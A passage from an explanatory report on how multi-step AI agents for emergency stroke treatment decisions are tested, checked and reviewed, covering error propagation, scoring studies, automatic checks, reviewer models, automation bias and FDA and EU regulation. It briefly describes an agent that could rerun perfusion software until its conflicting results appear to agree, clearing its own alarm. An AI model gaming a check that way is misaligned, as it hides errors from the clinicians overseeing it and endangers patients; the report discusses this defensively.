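| Rule at nine hours | She must meet the DAWN or DEFUSE-3 criteria | She needs an ASPECTS of at least 6, with no limit on core volume |
| Value that decides | Core 85 mL, which is wrong | ASPECTS 8, which is right |
| Recommendation | No thrombectomy | Thrombectomy |
| What the final reader sees | A refusal with correct arithmetic and a genuine citation | The right recommendation next to a large core |

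Under the 2019 edition of the guideline, the report might read "Left M1 occlusion. Core 85 mL, mismatch ratio 1.3. Does not meet criteria for late thrombectomy." Each sentence is consistent with the one before it. A reader who recalculated the ratio and checked the guideline would find no mistake, because the only false statement is the core volume, and the evidence that it is wrong is in the perfusion curves.

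A doctor could catch the error from the ASPECTS if the report included it. *ASPECTS as a surrogate marker of core-perfusion mismatch* examined 182 patients who had CT perfusion between 4.5 and 24 hours after they were last seen well. Of these, 86 percent had a mismatch of at least 15 mL and a ratio of at least 1.8. Among patients with a mismatch, 74 percent had an ASPECTS of 7 or more, compared with 19 percent of those without one. These figures imply that about 96 percent of patients who scored 7 or more had a mismatch. A doctor who sees a ratio of 1.3 with an ASPECTS of 8 should therefore suspect an error.

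Under the 2026 edition, the wrong number doesn't lead to the wrong recommendation for her, but it could still affect her care. A doctor who reads "core 85 mL" might expect a poor recovery, spend time discussing whether the procedure is worthwhile, or decide against it. The fuller formula would count the agent's recommendation as sound even if she went untreated.

The false volume could also lead the agent to apply the wrong 2026 rule. According to *Effectiveness of endovascular thrombectomy in large-core ischemic stroke*, researchers commonly call a core large if the ASPECTS is below 6 or the volume is at least 70 mL. An agent that noticed the 85 mL might label her a large-core patient and apply the rule for an ASPECTS of 3 to 5. At 72 and without serious swelling, she would probably still qualify. But that rule's age limit would wrongly exclude an 82-year-old with the same scans, since the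 correct rule, for an ASPECTS of 8, has no age limit.

The core was 65 mL too large, but an error of the same size elsewhere in the same report could be harmless. For example, the software might get the core right but overestimate the volume of tissue short of blood by 65 mL, which could happen if a narrowed neck artery delayed the contrast.

| Result | Core | Short of blood | Mismatch | Ratio | Meets DEFUSE-3 limits |
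|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 mL | 110 mL | 90 mL | 5.5 | Yes |
| Core 65 mL too large | 85 mL | 110 mL | 25 mL | 1.3 | No |
| Volume short of blood 65 mL too large | 20 mL | 175 mL | 155 mL | 8.8 | Yes |

The second error makes her look like an even better candidate, but she already qualified, so nothing changes under either edition. However, a patient with a core of 60 mL and 100 mL of tissue short of blood has a ratio of 1.7 and narrowly fails the DEFUSE-3 limits. Adding the same 65 mL would raise the ratio to 2.8 and make the patient appear to qualify.

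For a perfusion program, s therefore depends on which volume is wrong, which patient is in the scanner and which rule the agent applies. A hospital could estimate an average s for its own patients, but that average would change when the hospital updated the guideline.

### Correct answers from invalid workflows

A test that scores only the final answer can't detect harmless errors. *ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in clinical data analysis. In its 126 tasks, agents analyze a particular patient's records, sometimes alongside those of other patients. The records include notes, heart tracings, chest X-rays and heart ultrasounds from several hospital visits. The tasks don't cover emergency stroke care, and the researchers favored difficult ones, so the failure rates don't predict how a stroke agent would perform.

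Each agent had to submit intermediate files along with its answer. Software compared the answer with a reference solution and separately checked whether the files came from a valid analysis. The best system, GPT-5.6-Sol running in OpenAI's Codex, answered 54.0 percent of tasks correctly but passed every check on only 29.4 percent.

The researchers analyzed ten other configurations in more detail, pairing each of two models with five ways of organizing the work. Across 1,260 attempts, these agents gave 194 correct answers, 83 from a fully valid workflow and 111 from an invalid one. In 55 of the 111, the first check the agent failed was its choice of hospital visit or other clinical episode. In 51, the agent's prediction for the patient was close enough to the reference, but the predictive model behind it was too inaccurate to pass.

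All 55 episode failures appear to come from one type of task, in which the answer was a label for a pattern in the patients' data. The agents had used the wrong set of events and still chose the right label. Zhu and colleagues can't tell whether the agents were lucky or whether many wrong sets of events would have led to the same label. The same two models answered 3.9 and 4.7 percent of the tasks correctly without seeing any patient data, so some correct answers need no evidence.

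MedFlowBench found a similar gap when agents named a tumor correctly but couldn't locate it. A stroke workup is even more prone to this problem because its final answer can be just "thrombectomy" or "no thrombectomy". If the agent wrongly recorded that the invented patient's stroke began two hours ago, the agent would still pass a test that scored only the thrombectomy decision. The error would lower its score only if the test also covered thrombolysis or included a patient whose eligibility for thrombectomy depended on the time since onset.

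### What an ordered funnel can show

Zhu and colleagues also looked for where workflows first went wrong. They put 1,010 attempts through a fixed series of checks and dropped an attempt at the first check it failed. They left out the prediction tasks, whose reports lacked some of the checks.

| Check | Attempts still valid | Share of all attempts | First failures here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files complete and readable | 932 | 92.3% | 78 |
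| Right patient | 899 | 89.0% | 33 |
| Right episode | 59 | 5.8% | 840 |
| Right time window | 57 | 5.6% | 2 |
| Valid analysis | 0 | 0% | 57 |

The drop from 89.0 to 5.8 percent reflects that the agents nearly always had the right patient but rarely assembled the right admissions, intensive care stays or examinations. Some linked one chest X-ray to several admissions, and others compared heart ultrasounds that weren't consecutive. The equivalent in stroke would be an agent that opened the invented patient's own chart but used the CT from an earlier admission, an error that checking her name and birth date wouldn't catch.

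The funnel is much less informative about the later checks. Only 59 attempts reached the time-window check, and two of them failed it. The other 951 had already failed an earlier check, so the funnel doesn't count any mistakes they made with time.

The order of the checks also affects which error appears to be the cause. Among the 111 correct answers from invalid workflows, 55 failed the episode check, and 55 failed the checks for time alignment and for combining different kinds of data. Zhu and colleagues note that one wrong set of events can fail several checks at once. If these are the same 55 submissions, as seems likely, putting the time check first would have relabeled the 55 episode failures as time failures, even though the agents' work was the same. Adding up all the failed checks instead would count one mistake several times.

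Another analysis provides some independent evidence that episodes matter. Zhu and colleagues rated how much work each task required to link records to episodes, then compared similar tasks. An increase of one standard deviation in this rating was associated with a 20-point drop in the share of fully valid workflows (95 percent confidence interval, 10 to 30 points). But the tasks came from only 20 templates, and no second person checked the ratings, so harder templates could explain part of the association.

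### Scoring the steps and the answer

Step-level scoring would have caught the invalid workflows in ClinLens, but it can't replace a check of the final answer. In *APIFlow-Bench*, 169 of 219 failed runs on the 20-task chains passed every check on the state of the software and failed only when the agent delivered its answer. Nearly all of these runs came from two of the nine simulated settings, so the proportion may not apply elsewhere. In stroke, the equivalent would be a workup with correct tool results but a report that names the wrong side.

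Step-level scoring also counts errors that have no effect on the patient, such as the NIHSS of 12. It requires a trusted correct value for every step, which takes a lot of work to produce, and it can penalize a valid approach that differs from the reference. Final-answer scoring takes less work and is closer to what matters for treatment, but its result depends heavily on the test cases. If most of them were as clear as the invented patient's case, an agent could make many errors and still score well.

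Neither method can show which error caused a wrong decision. An evaluator could find out by correcting one value and rerunning the later steps. For the invented patient with the false core, the evaluator would replace 85 mL with 20 mL and keep everything else the same. Under the 2019 edition, the recommendation should change from no thrombectomy to thrombectomy, which would identify the core volume as the cause. Under the 2026 edition, it should stay the same. Because an agent can also vary between identical runs, the evaluator would have to run the steps several times with each volume before attributing a difference to the correction. Doing this for many patients would also give a measured value of s for each kind of error, to replace the illustrative 0.5.

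## Automatic checks and human review between steps

An evaluator who knows the true core volume can replace the false 85 mL with 20 mL, but nobody knows the true volume while the hypothetical patient is in the scanner. A check during the run has to find the error quickly from other evidence, either automatically or by showing that evidence to a clinician.

### What automatic checks catch and miss

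| Check | Example it would catch | Example it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and input | A head CT from two years ago sent to the ASPECTS tool | A registration mistake that puts the same wrong name on every scan and note |
| Image quality | A low, broad arterial curve | An old infarct that the software counts as new core |
| Range and unit | An ASPECTS of 14 | An ASPECTS of 4 for a scan that should score 8 |
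| Agreement between tools | An ASPECTS of 8 with a core of 85 mL | Two results that the same head movement has spoiled |
| Second model as reviewer | "Onset 2 hours ago" in the draft when the notes put last known well at nine hours | A mistake in the notes themselves |
| Refusal to continue | A thrombolysis recommendation with no last-known-well time | A wrong time in the right field |
| Source log | A core volume that no tool returned | A wrong volume that a tool did return |

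Most of these checks are ordinary software and add almost no time, but each detects only a narrow range of problems. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a diabetes screening system with four rule-based checks on its reports. The checks caught all 12 errors that the researchers planted and flagged none of 12 clean reports. However, the researchers had designed three of these errors for each check, so the test mainly shows that the checks find the errors they were built to find.

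*PathWISE* (2026), a paper on software that turns cancer-care flowcharts into computer-readable rules, favors a fixed check over review by a language model. A reviewing model can make the same mistake as the model it reviews, whereas a compiler, which translates the rules into working code, rejects an invented diagnosis code or an undefined term. But a compiler would accept both the current rule and an outdated core limit of 70 mL.

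An image-quality gate needs a threshold. Kim and colleagues' rules for a valid arterial curve would probably have stopped the scan that produced the 85 mL figure in the patient with a weak heart. In their test, RAPID's warnings missed more than a third of the poor scans, so a gate that relied on them would let many through. A stricter gate would stop more poor scans but also more usable ones, probably most often in severe strokes.

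Refusing to continue works best when software, rather than the language model, controls which step may come next. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sketches three hypothetical systems of this kind for pathology laboratories. Each case has a recorded state and a fixed list of allowed next steps. In one sketch, when a case has incomplete information, the only allowed next step is to ask the pathologist a question.

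In stroke, an agent that is missing a value should withhold only the recommendations that depend on it. Without a last-known-well time, the agent shouldn't recommend standard-window thrombolysis. Missing perfusion volumes needn't delay a late-window thrombectomy recommendation.

A source log reveals few errors by itself, because it would correctly list the perfusion software as the source of a false 85 mL. It is still worth keeping because it lets a doctor go straight from the number to the curves it was calculated from. If a software version later turns out to be faulty, the hospital can also use the log to find the affected patients.

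### An ASPECTS of 8 with a core of 85 mL

The false core is a good case for checking agreement between tools, because the plain CT and the perfusion scan measure damage in different ways. Suppose the software stops whenever the ASPECTS is 7 or more and the core is 70 mL or more. These cutoffs are illustrative, and a hospital would have to set its own. For the invented patient, the check would run like this:

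1. The perfusion software returns a core of 85 mL. The ASPECTS tool has already returned 8.
2. The software finds that the two results break the rule. A core of 85 mL would extend far beyond the two small regions behind her ASPECTS of 8. Unless the stroke began shortly before the neighbor found her, the plain CT should show much of that damage.
3. The software blocks the guideline step and shows a clinician the arterial curve, the movement graph and the core map next to the plain CT.
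4. The clinician sees a low, broad, late curve, suspects a weak heart and marks the volume as unreliable.
5. The agent resumes without the core volume and recommends thrombectomy under the 2026 rule.

An alarm should pause only the agent's recommendation. If the occlusion detector alerts the stroke team directly, the team can prepare for thrombectomy while someone looks at the perfusion curves. The agent also shouldn't be able to clear the alarm itself. If it could rerun the perfusion software with other settings, it might find settings that give a small enough core, and the final results would appear to agree.

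The same rule would fail in some patients and raise false alarms in others:

| Situation | ASPECTS | Core | What the check does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak heart inflates the core | 8, correct | 85 mL, true value 20 | Stops, correctly |
| Head movement spoils both results | 4, true value 8 | 85 mL, true value 20 | Misses both errors |
| Smaller overestimate | 8, correct | 65 mL, true value 20 | Misses the error |
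| Head movement hides the core | 7, correct | 0 mL, true value 40 | Misses the error |
| ASPECTS tool overlooks damage | 8, true value 4 | 85 mL, correct | Stops, but the core is right |
| Scan an hour after onset, before the plain CT has changed | 9, correct | 85 mL, correct | False alarm |
| Large infarct outside the middle cerebral artery's territory | 10, correct | 85 mL, correct | False alarm |

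The smaller overestimate could still do harm. A core of 65 mL fails the DEFUSE-3 ratio limit in this patient, so an agent using the 2019 guideline would wrongly exclude her without raising an alarm. Lowering the core cutoff would catch this error but produce more false alarms.

The check doesn't show which result is wrong, so the clinician has to look at both scans. A hospital could estimate the false-alarm rate by running the check on its own past scans. For patients scanned very early, it might then have the check add a note instead of stopping the workflow.

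### A second model as reviewer

A second language model can check things that fixed rules can't, such as whether a draft matches the wording of a nurse's note. In the test by Eminovic and colleagues, rules and a reviewing model together removed about a third of serious errors from simulated radiology paperwork, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. But error rates depended more on which agent did the work than on the safeguards, so a hospital may gain more from choosing a better agent than from adding a reviewer to a poor one.

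*Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, a review by Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025), makes the much broader claim that evidence suggests "0–42% error reduction in controlled settings" from agentic designs. The five studies in its summary table measured different things, and none tested one agent reviewing another's conclusions about a patient's scan.

In *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model access to documents about contrast agents. One radiologist judged its answers to 100 invented consultations and found hallucinations in 8 percent without the documents and none with them. The only zero in the table is this rate of remaining errors, which means a reduction of 100 percent. That is well outside the review's range, and it came from retrieval rather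 than from a reviewer. A training method in the table cut false mentions of earlier scans 4.8-fold, or by about 79 percent, which is also outside the range.

The table attributes the 42 percent to the system in *Towards Detecting LLMs Hallucination via Markov Chain-based Multi-agent Debate Framework* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024). Three agents checked general factual claims: one tended to trust a claim, one tended to doubt it, and one weighed both views. On 150 question-and-answer pairs, the system was right 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for the best alternative. On 50 longer answers, the figures were 72 and 64 percent. The preprint's main results don't include a 42 percent gain, but the review cites a later conference version.

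Another entry, a "35% improvement", is easier to trace. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*, asked models whether everyday photographs contained a given object. A second model challenged the first one's answer, and a third settled any disagreement. On a corrected set of questions, accuracy rose from 91.0 to 94.1 percent with one model and from 91.2 to 94.5 percent with another. Wrong answers fell by 34 and 38 percent respectively, which is probably the source of the review's figure.

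Debate also changed the kinds of errors the models made. On the hardest questions in the original set, GPT-4o reported far fewer objects that weren't there, but the share of real objects it recognized fell from 78.9 to 73.5 percent. A stroke reviewer with the same tendency would remove some invented clots but also dismiss some real ones. Lin and colleagues also found that a model quickly adopted the other's answer when shown it in full. They had each model answer alone first and then passed on only part of the first model's reasoning.

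The review's remaining figure is "28% better calibration", meaning agents' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) gave debating agents a measure of one another's confidence. Its main results concern accuracy, which rose from 53 percent to at most 55 percent on average. Accuracy reached 67 percent with a perfect confidence measure, but such a measure requires already knowing the answers. Passing a detector's confidence to a reviewer is still sensible, but the benefit depends on how reliable that confidence is.

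These studies therefore can't be used to estimate how many errors a reviewing agent would catch in stroke. Adding agents can also introduce errors. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) compared a multi-agent system with a single agent. The multi-agent system misclassified the status of a result 7 times, compared with 3 for the single agent, and got the direction of a trend wrong 4 times, compared with none. The single agent made one calculation error, and the multi-agent system made none. The counts are small, but they are a reason to test a reviewing agent before adding it.

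*BLUEmed* (2026) points out that a single reviewing model can reach a coherent but wrong judgment. It may also fail to notice when one medical term has replaced another. For example, a stroke report would read just as smoothly with "penumbra" in place of "core".

### Monitoring a hemorrhage detector

Some faults, such as a detector getting worse after a hospital changes its scanner settings, become visible only across many patients. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for Viz.ai's brain hemorrhage detector. Nine language models read the impressions of radiologists' reports on 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals and recorded whether each described acute bleeding. Their combined answers were the standard for judging the detector.

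The paper concludes that a group of models is more reliable than one. Its main evidence is a correlation score on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The detector scored 0.571 against the combined answer of all nine models and 0.522 against GPT-4o alone. But these scores measure how well the detector agreed with the models, so they don't show that the combined answer was closer to the truth.

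Two radiologists also read a sample of the reports, mostly ones where the detector and the models had disagreed. Among the 1,490 reports clear enough to classify, one of the two best models recognized 85 percent of those that described bleeding, but wrongly reported bleeding for 28 percent of those that didn't. This sample was harder than ordinary reports, so the model would probably do better in routine use.

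Using several models didn't remove their shared errors. All nine received the same instructions, which specified only "intracranial" bleeding, and they often misclassified bleeding or swelling of the scalp. The radiologists could also see the detector's result before writing their reports, so if a radiologist accepted a false alarm, the monitor would count it as a correct detection. A monitor like this also can't protect the patient being scanned, because it needs the finished report.

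### Testing a correction before applying it

*MISeg-Agent* (An, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines automatic checks with human approval while a case is still in progress. The system corrects outlines of abdominal organs, tumors and the aorta on CT. One program looks for places where an outline is probably too large or too small and suggests a correction point for each. The system tries each point on a copy of the outline, screens the results and shows them to a person, who decides which to apply.

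The researchers tested this on 120 cases, scoring each outline from 0 (no overlap with the correct outline) to 1 (perfect overlap). The starting outlines averaged 0.927, and applying every suggested correction lowered the average to 0.701. Applying only a few screened suggestions gave 0.892, which was better than applying the same number of unscreened ones (0.870) but still below the starting score. An agent that applied its own corrections without approval would have made the outlines worse on average.

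Human judgment made the suggestions useful. Three people corrected the same cases with and without the system's help, using the same starting outlines and the same number of correction points. Their corrected outlines scored 0.938 with help and 0.898 when they had to find the errors themselves. If the starting outlines were the ones that averaged 0.927, unaided correction lowered the average score. The comparison doesn't show which part of the system helped.

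In the main test, the three people rejected 945 of the 1,406 suggestions they ruled on. An undergraduate with limited knowledge of medical images accepted 55 percent, a postdoctoral researcher 28 percent and a doctoral student 19 percent. The undergraduate's final outlines were also the least accurate. Three people are too few to show that inexperience was the cause, but this is the pattern one would expect from automation bias.

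An and colleagues also warn that the screening step uses the same error map that produced the suggestions, so it can repeat that map's mistakes. A stroke service should therefore avoid checking a core volume against another value calculated from the same perfusion curves.

### How people respond to wrong results

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on automation bias in radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

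| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists could see the images, whereas a doctor who reviews only the finished stroke report has less evidence for questioning it. The percentages don't transfer directly to a hospital, because the suggestions were simulated and almost a third of the later ones were wrong. Doctors might trust a real tool more if it were right far more often, which could make its rare errors harder to notice.

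*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but when the advice was incorrect, their accuracy fell well below its level without AI. The paper also reports that people defer more to an AI result when it is harder to verify. Explanations don't reliably prevent this and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

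The evidence on language models is more mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized simulation of a voice assistant for physicians, reports a sign of overreliance. It also cites an earlier randomized study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. Physicians can evidently underuse good advice as well as rely too much on bad advice.

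*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real consultations. Physicians' notes didn't differ detectably between patients who had used the chatbot and those who hadn't. The researchers consider this evidence that physicians hadn't directly adopted the chatbot's content. It could also mean that the physicians used the chatbot little. The comparison covered notes in general, so it doesn't show what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

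### What a reviewer needs to see

If people defer more when checking is harder, a stroke system should make the evidence easy to check. Another paragraph of explanation from the agent would help less than the original material:

| Upstream error | In the finished report | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent counts from the neighbor's discovery | "2 hours since onset" | The daughter's and neighbor's statements, with clock times |
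| ASPECTS of 4 instead of 8 | "ASPECTS 4" | The plain CT with the ten regions marked |
| Core of 85 mL instead of 20 | "Large core" | The arterial curve and movement graph |
| The detector never assessed the basilar artery | "No large vessel occlusion" | A list of the vessels assessed |
| The agent reads a scan from an earlier admission | "No bleeding" | The image with its date |
| The agent applies the 2019 rule | A genuine citation | The edition and the full text of the rule |

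A doctor in a hurry can't check all of this for every patient, so the screen should show the values that decide the treatment first. For the invented patient, these are the last-known-well time, the site of the blockage and the ASPECTS. The details of her NIHSS can come later, because a small error there wouldn't change the decision.

Doctors should also interpret the images themselves before they see the agent's conclusion, for the same reason that Lin and colleagues first had their models answer separately. In stroke, this needn't take extra time if the occlusion alert goes straight to the team.

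### Where to put human review

A hospital could require approval after every step, at selected checkpoints or only at the end. The pooled analysis of early thrombectomy trials makes it possible to estimate roughly how much delay each choice can justify. The gain from thrombectomy fell from 39.2 percentage points at 3 hours to 30.2 at 6 hours, or about 0.05 points per minute. A patient who wrongly goes untreated loses at least 30 points in that period. For review to do more good than harm, the share of patients it saves from a wrongly refused thrombectomy must exceed

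minutes of delay × 0.05 ÷ 30

Suppose each review takes two minutes, and an alarm stops one run in ten for another three.

| Placement | Average delay | Patients the review must save |
|---|---|---|
| After each of the five steps | 10 minutes | 1 in 60 |
| Once before the recommendation, and after any alarm | 2.3 minutes | 1 in 260 |
| Only at the end | 2 minutes | 1 in 300 |

The review times are made up, and real delays could be much longer because someone has to find a doctor for each review. If each review meant a five-minute wait, approving every step would take 35 minutes, and review would have to save 1 patient in 17. The calculation leaves out other benefits, such as preventing a dangerous dose of a clot-dissolving drug. Each minute of delay probably does less harm to patients whom doctors select by imaging in the late window.

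Having a doctor review the work at selected checkpoints seems best. It takes little more time than a single review at the end, and the doctor sees any conflict before the agent has written a persuasive recommendation. Requiring approval after every step would catch some errors earlier, but most requests would be for correct results, and doctors might start approving them without checking. Ngo and colleagues list alert fatigue as the main risk of automatic proofreading.

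Their sketches also suggest where to put the checkpoints. An agent can read records without asking, but it needs approval before it orders a test or sends a message outside the department. A stroke agent could likewise run its calculations freely, but the results would need approval before anyone acted on them. For the invented patient, a nurse could confirm her identity and last-known-well time with her daughter during the scan, without causing a delay. A doctor would check the plain CT for bleeding before any thrombolysis, and the software would flag conflicting results for review.

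The case for fewer checks is strongest where no stroke specialist is on call. In a small hospital at night, a checkpoint that only a specialist can clear could turn a two-minute review into a long wait. There may be no expert reading available at all, and an unreviewed result from a detector that is usually right could be better than nothing. Smaller hospitals also gained the most time in the Swedish study by Karlsson and colleagues.

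Such a hospital could alert the regional thrombectomy center to a suspected M1 occlusion without local review, because a false alarm usually takes only a phone call and a few minutes of a doctor's time. A result that would withhold treatment, such as "does not qualify, core 85 mL", should wait for a person to review it. If the agent sends the scans and curves with the alert, a doctor at the regional center can review them while the small hospital arranges the ambulance.

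## Regulation and responsibility when steps run unreviewed

The US regulator authorized the occlusion detector on the assumption that a doctor would open the images after an alert. A small hospital that sends the alert straight to a regional center is using the detector much as intended. An agent departs from that intended use if it records the same alert as a finding and recommends treatment from it.

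### What the authorization of one tool covers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes a medical device for a stated intended use, which includes who will use it and for what. FDA first authorized Viz.ai's occlusion detector under the name ContaCT. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for ContaCT* calls it a "notification-only, parallel workflow tool" and puts it in Class II, the middle of three risk classes. "Parallel" means the alert goes out while the usual reading of the scan continues.

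The table compares the terms of FDA's authorization letter with what the five-step agent would do.

| | ContaCT as authorized | The five-step agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the result | A neurovascular specialist | A language model |
| What the result is | A suspected occlusion, with advice to review the images | A finding, "left M1 occlusion" |
| What happens next | The specialist opens the full-quality images and evaluates the patient | The agent runs the perfusion and guideline steps |
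| When a doctor decides | After the evaluation and a discussion with the treating physician | After reading the finished draft |

The detector is now called Viz LVO. A copy of its 2022 clearance, kept by the consultancy Innolitics, adds that nobody should rely on it "to make or confirm diagnosis". FDA's letter *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) reminded health care providers what such alerts are for, probably because some hospitals were not using them as intended.

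The perfusion program RAPID received a broader clearance in 2018. Physicians may use its volumes to help select patients for thrombectomy if they have a known occlusion of the internal carotid or M1. But the occlusion alert isn't authorized to confirm that occlusion. An agent that passed the invented patient from one tool to the other would skip having a doctor look at the angiogram, which both authorizations depend on.

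### Whether the agent is a device

US law excludes clinical decision support software from device regulation only if it meets four criteria. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance isn't binding, but it is the best available indication of how the agency would treat a stroke agent.

| To escape regulation, the software must | The five-step agent |
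|---|---|
| Not analyze medical images or signals | Fails if its own software reads the scans |
| Work from medical information, such as symptoms, reports and guidelines | Arguable if it receives only text from other devices |
| Support a professional's judgment without giving a specific directive | Fails if it recommends one treatment |
| Let the professional independently review the basis for its advice | Fails because the decision is urgent |

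Under its guidance, the FDA generally counts the output of a legally marketed device as medical information if the device is used in line with its labeling. This gives some support to a developer who argues that the language model never processes a scan. The argument is weak for step 2 of the example, because an agent that treats an occlusion alert as a diagnosis isn't using the device in line with its labeling.

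Two of the FDA's examples show that the argument wouldn't qualify the agent for the exclusion anyway. One program takes a radiologist's score from a suspected stroke patient's head CT and indicates whether to start a specific drug. Another takes the radiologist's findings and the admission information and indicates whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke center. A radiologist has already read the scan in both examples, but the FDA still considers both programs devices because they give a specific output for an urgent decision. An agent that gets its ASPECTS from software rather than a radiologist has an even weaker claim to the exclusion.

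The FDA regulates some decision-support software more strictly when the care is urgent. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials Faruq and Deoras contrast a program that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain with one that does so after an acute injury. The FDA intends to enforce device requirements only on the second. It also doesn't intend to enforce them on software that summarizes a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis, if a professional reviews and finalizes the text. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes the researcher Bill Lotter, who expects the new guidance to change little for programs that analyze images directly. A hospital might therefore use a language model to draft routine reports with little FDA oversight, but the same model in a stroke workup would count as a device.

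Adding human checkpoints wouldn't change this. The FDA reasons that a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. Its reasoning fits the evidence that doctors often follow wrong suggestions even when they can see the images. Checkpoints may still make the agent safer, and so easier to authorize.

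### Who makes the finished device

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. The FDA says on its page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is not guidance, proposes no policy, and doesn't address whether the agency already has the legal authority to act on the ideas in it.

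According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device and couldn't rely only on an evaluation of the language model inside it. For the stroke agent, the finished device would include the connecting software, the instructions and the guideline collection. The imaging tools' separate clearances cover none of these.

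The chain therefore looks like a new device, because its intended use is to recommend treatment from several combined results, which goes beyond issuing an alert or reporting volumes. The manufacturer would most naturally be the integrator, the company that connects the tools to the language model and sells the result. A hospital that assembled an agent for its own patients would be doing the same work as an integrator, but it is less clear how US rules would apply to it.

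The FDA proposes no separate framework for agents, but it asks whether they need extra oversight. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the features that raise this question, all of which the five-step agent has: autonomous action over several steps, the use of outside tools, and fewer opportunities for human review.

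Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes tests under consideration in which an agent would have to show that it plans within safe limits, recognizes tool errors and stops for a person before an irreversible action. A good test of whether it recognizes tool errors would include believable ones, such as the core of 85 mL, as well as crashes. Other tests would cover unit conversions, repeated runs and false confidence. A manufacturer might then run the agent on live cases with its results hidden from the treating team, which would suit stroke because it would not delay treatment.

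The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The paper uses stroke as an example, rating software that starts a thrombolysis order set by itself as riskier than software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat. The five-step agent only drafts a report, so it would score lower for independence. But the FDA also rates advice on adjusting insulin as high risk, even though the advice is "just information", as Innolitics puts it. A draft stating that the invented patient doesn't qualify for thrombectomy also belongs in the high-risk range.

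Companies don't yet know what evidence a given score would require because, as Covington points out, the paper doesn't link the scores to the three device classes or to specific tests. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two-part scale but asks the agency to refine it. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI within the coming year. But Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later.

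There is also little precedent. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. But Innolitics cites the December 2025 clearance of UpDoc, which uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The two sources may define a generative AI device differently, because UpDoc's model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the medical content. A stroke agent whose model chose the steps itself would go well beyond that design.

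### When the language model changes

The company that supplies the language model may update it without the integrator asking. The imaging tools would stay the same, but the agent might word its searches differently or drop a warning it used to keep. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a device can also change through its prompts, its retrieval methods or the logic that connects its steps. Replacing the 2019 stroke guideline with the 2026 edition would therefore change the device too.

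The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls. An integrator could require advance notice and keep using a fixed version until it has tested the new one. It could also agree with the FDA on a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes it may make and how it will test them. The paper also raises the idea of a voluntary file in which the model's developer gives the FDA confidential information about the model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, so the integrator would still have to prove that the agent is safe and effective.

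Innolitics has suggested rerunning a test set every night to catch unannounced updates. This is a sensible precaution, but it would miss rare errors. An update that produced no new errors on 200 representative cases could still cause them in up to about 1.5 percent of patients.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device companies, strongly supports this trade because a study before launch covers only one version of the model. That is a fair point, but monitoring works poorly when errors are hard to see. A bad outcome may not reveal that a patient wrongly went without thrombectomy, because many patients who never qualified for it also do badly. If the agent wrongly withheld treatment from 1 patient in 100, and independent doctors reviewed a random 50 of every 1,000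 cases, they would have only about a 40 percent chance of seeing even one of these errors. A stroke service would do better to review every case in which the agent advised against treatment.

### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation addresses combined tools more directly. A company may combine certified devices in one system, but if the combination doesn't fit their original intended purposes, the whole system counts as a device in its own right. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties. Both rules suggest that the integrator is responsible. The regulation also puts software in its highest risk class if decisions based on it could cause death or irreversible harm, as a wrong stroke recommendation could.

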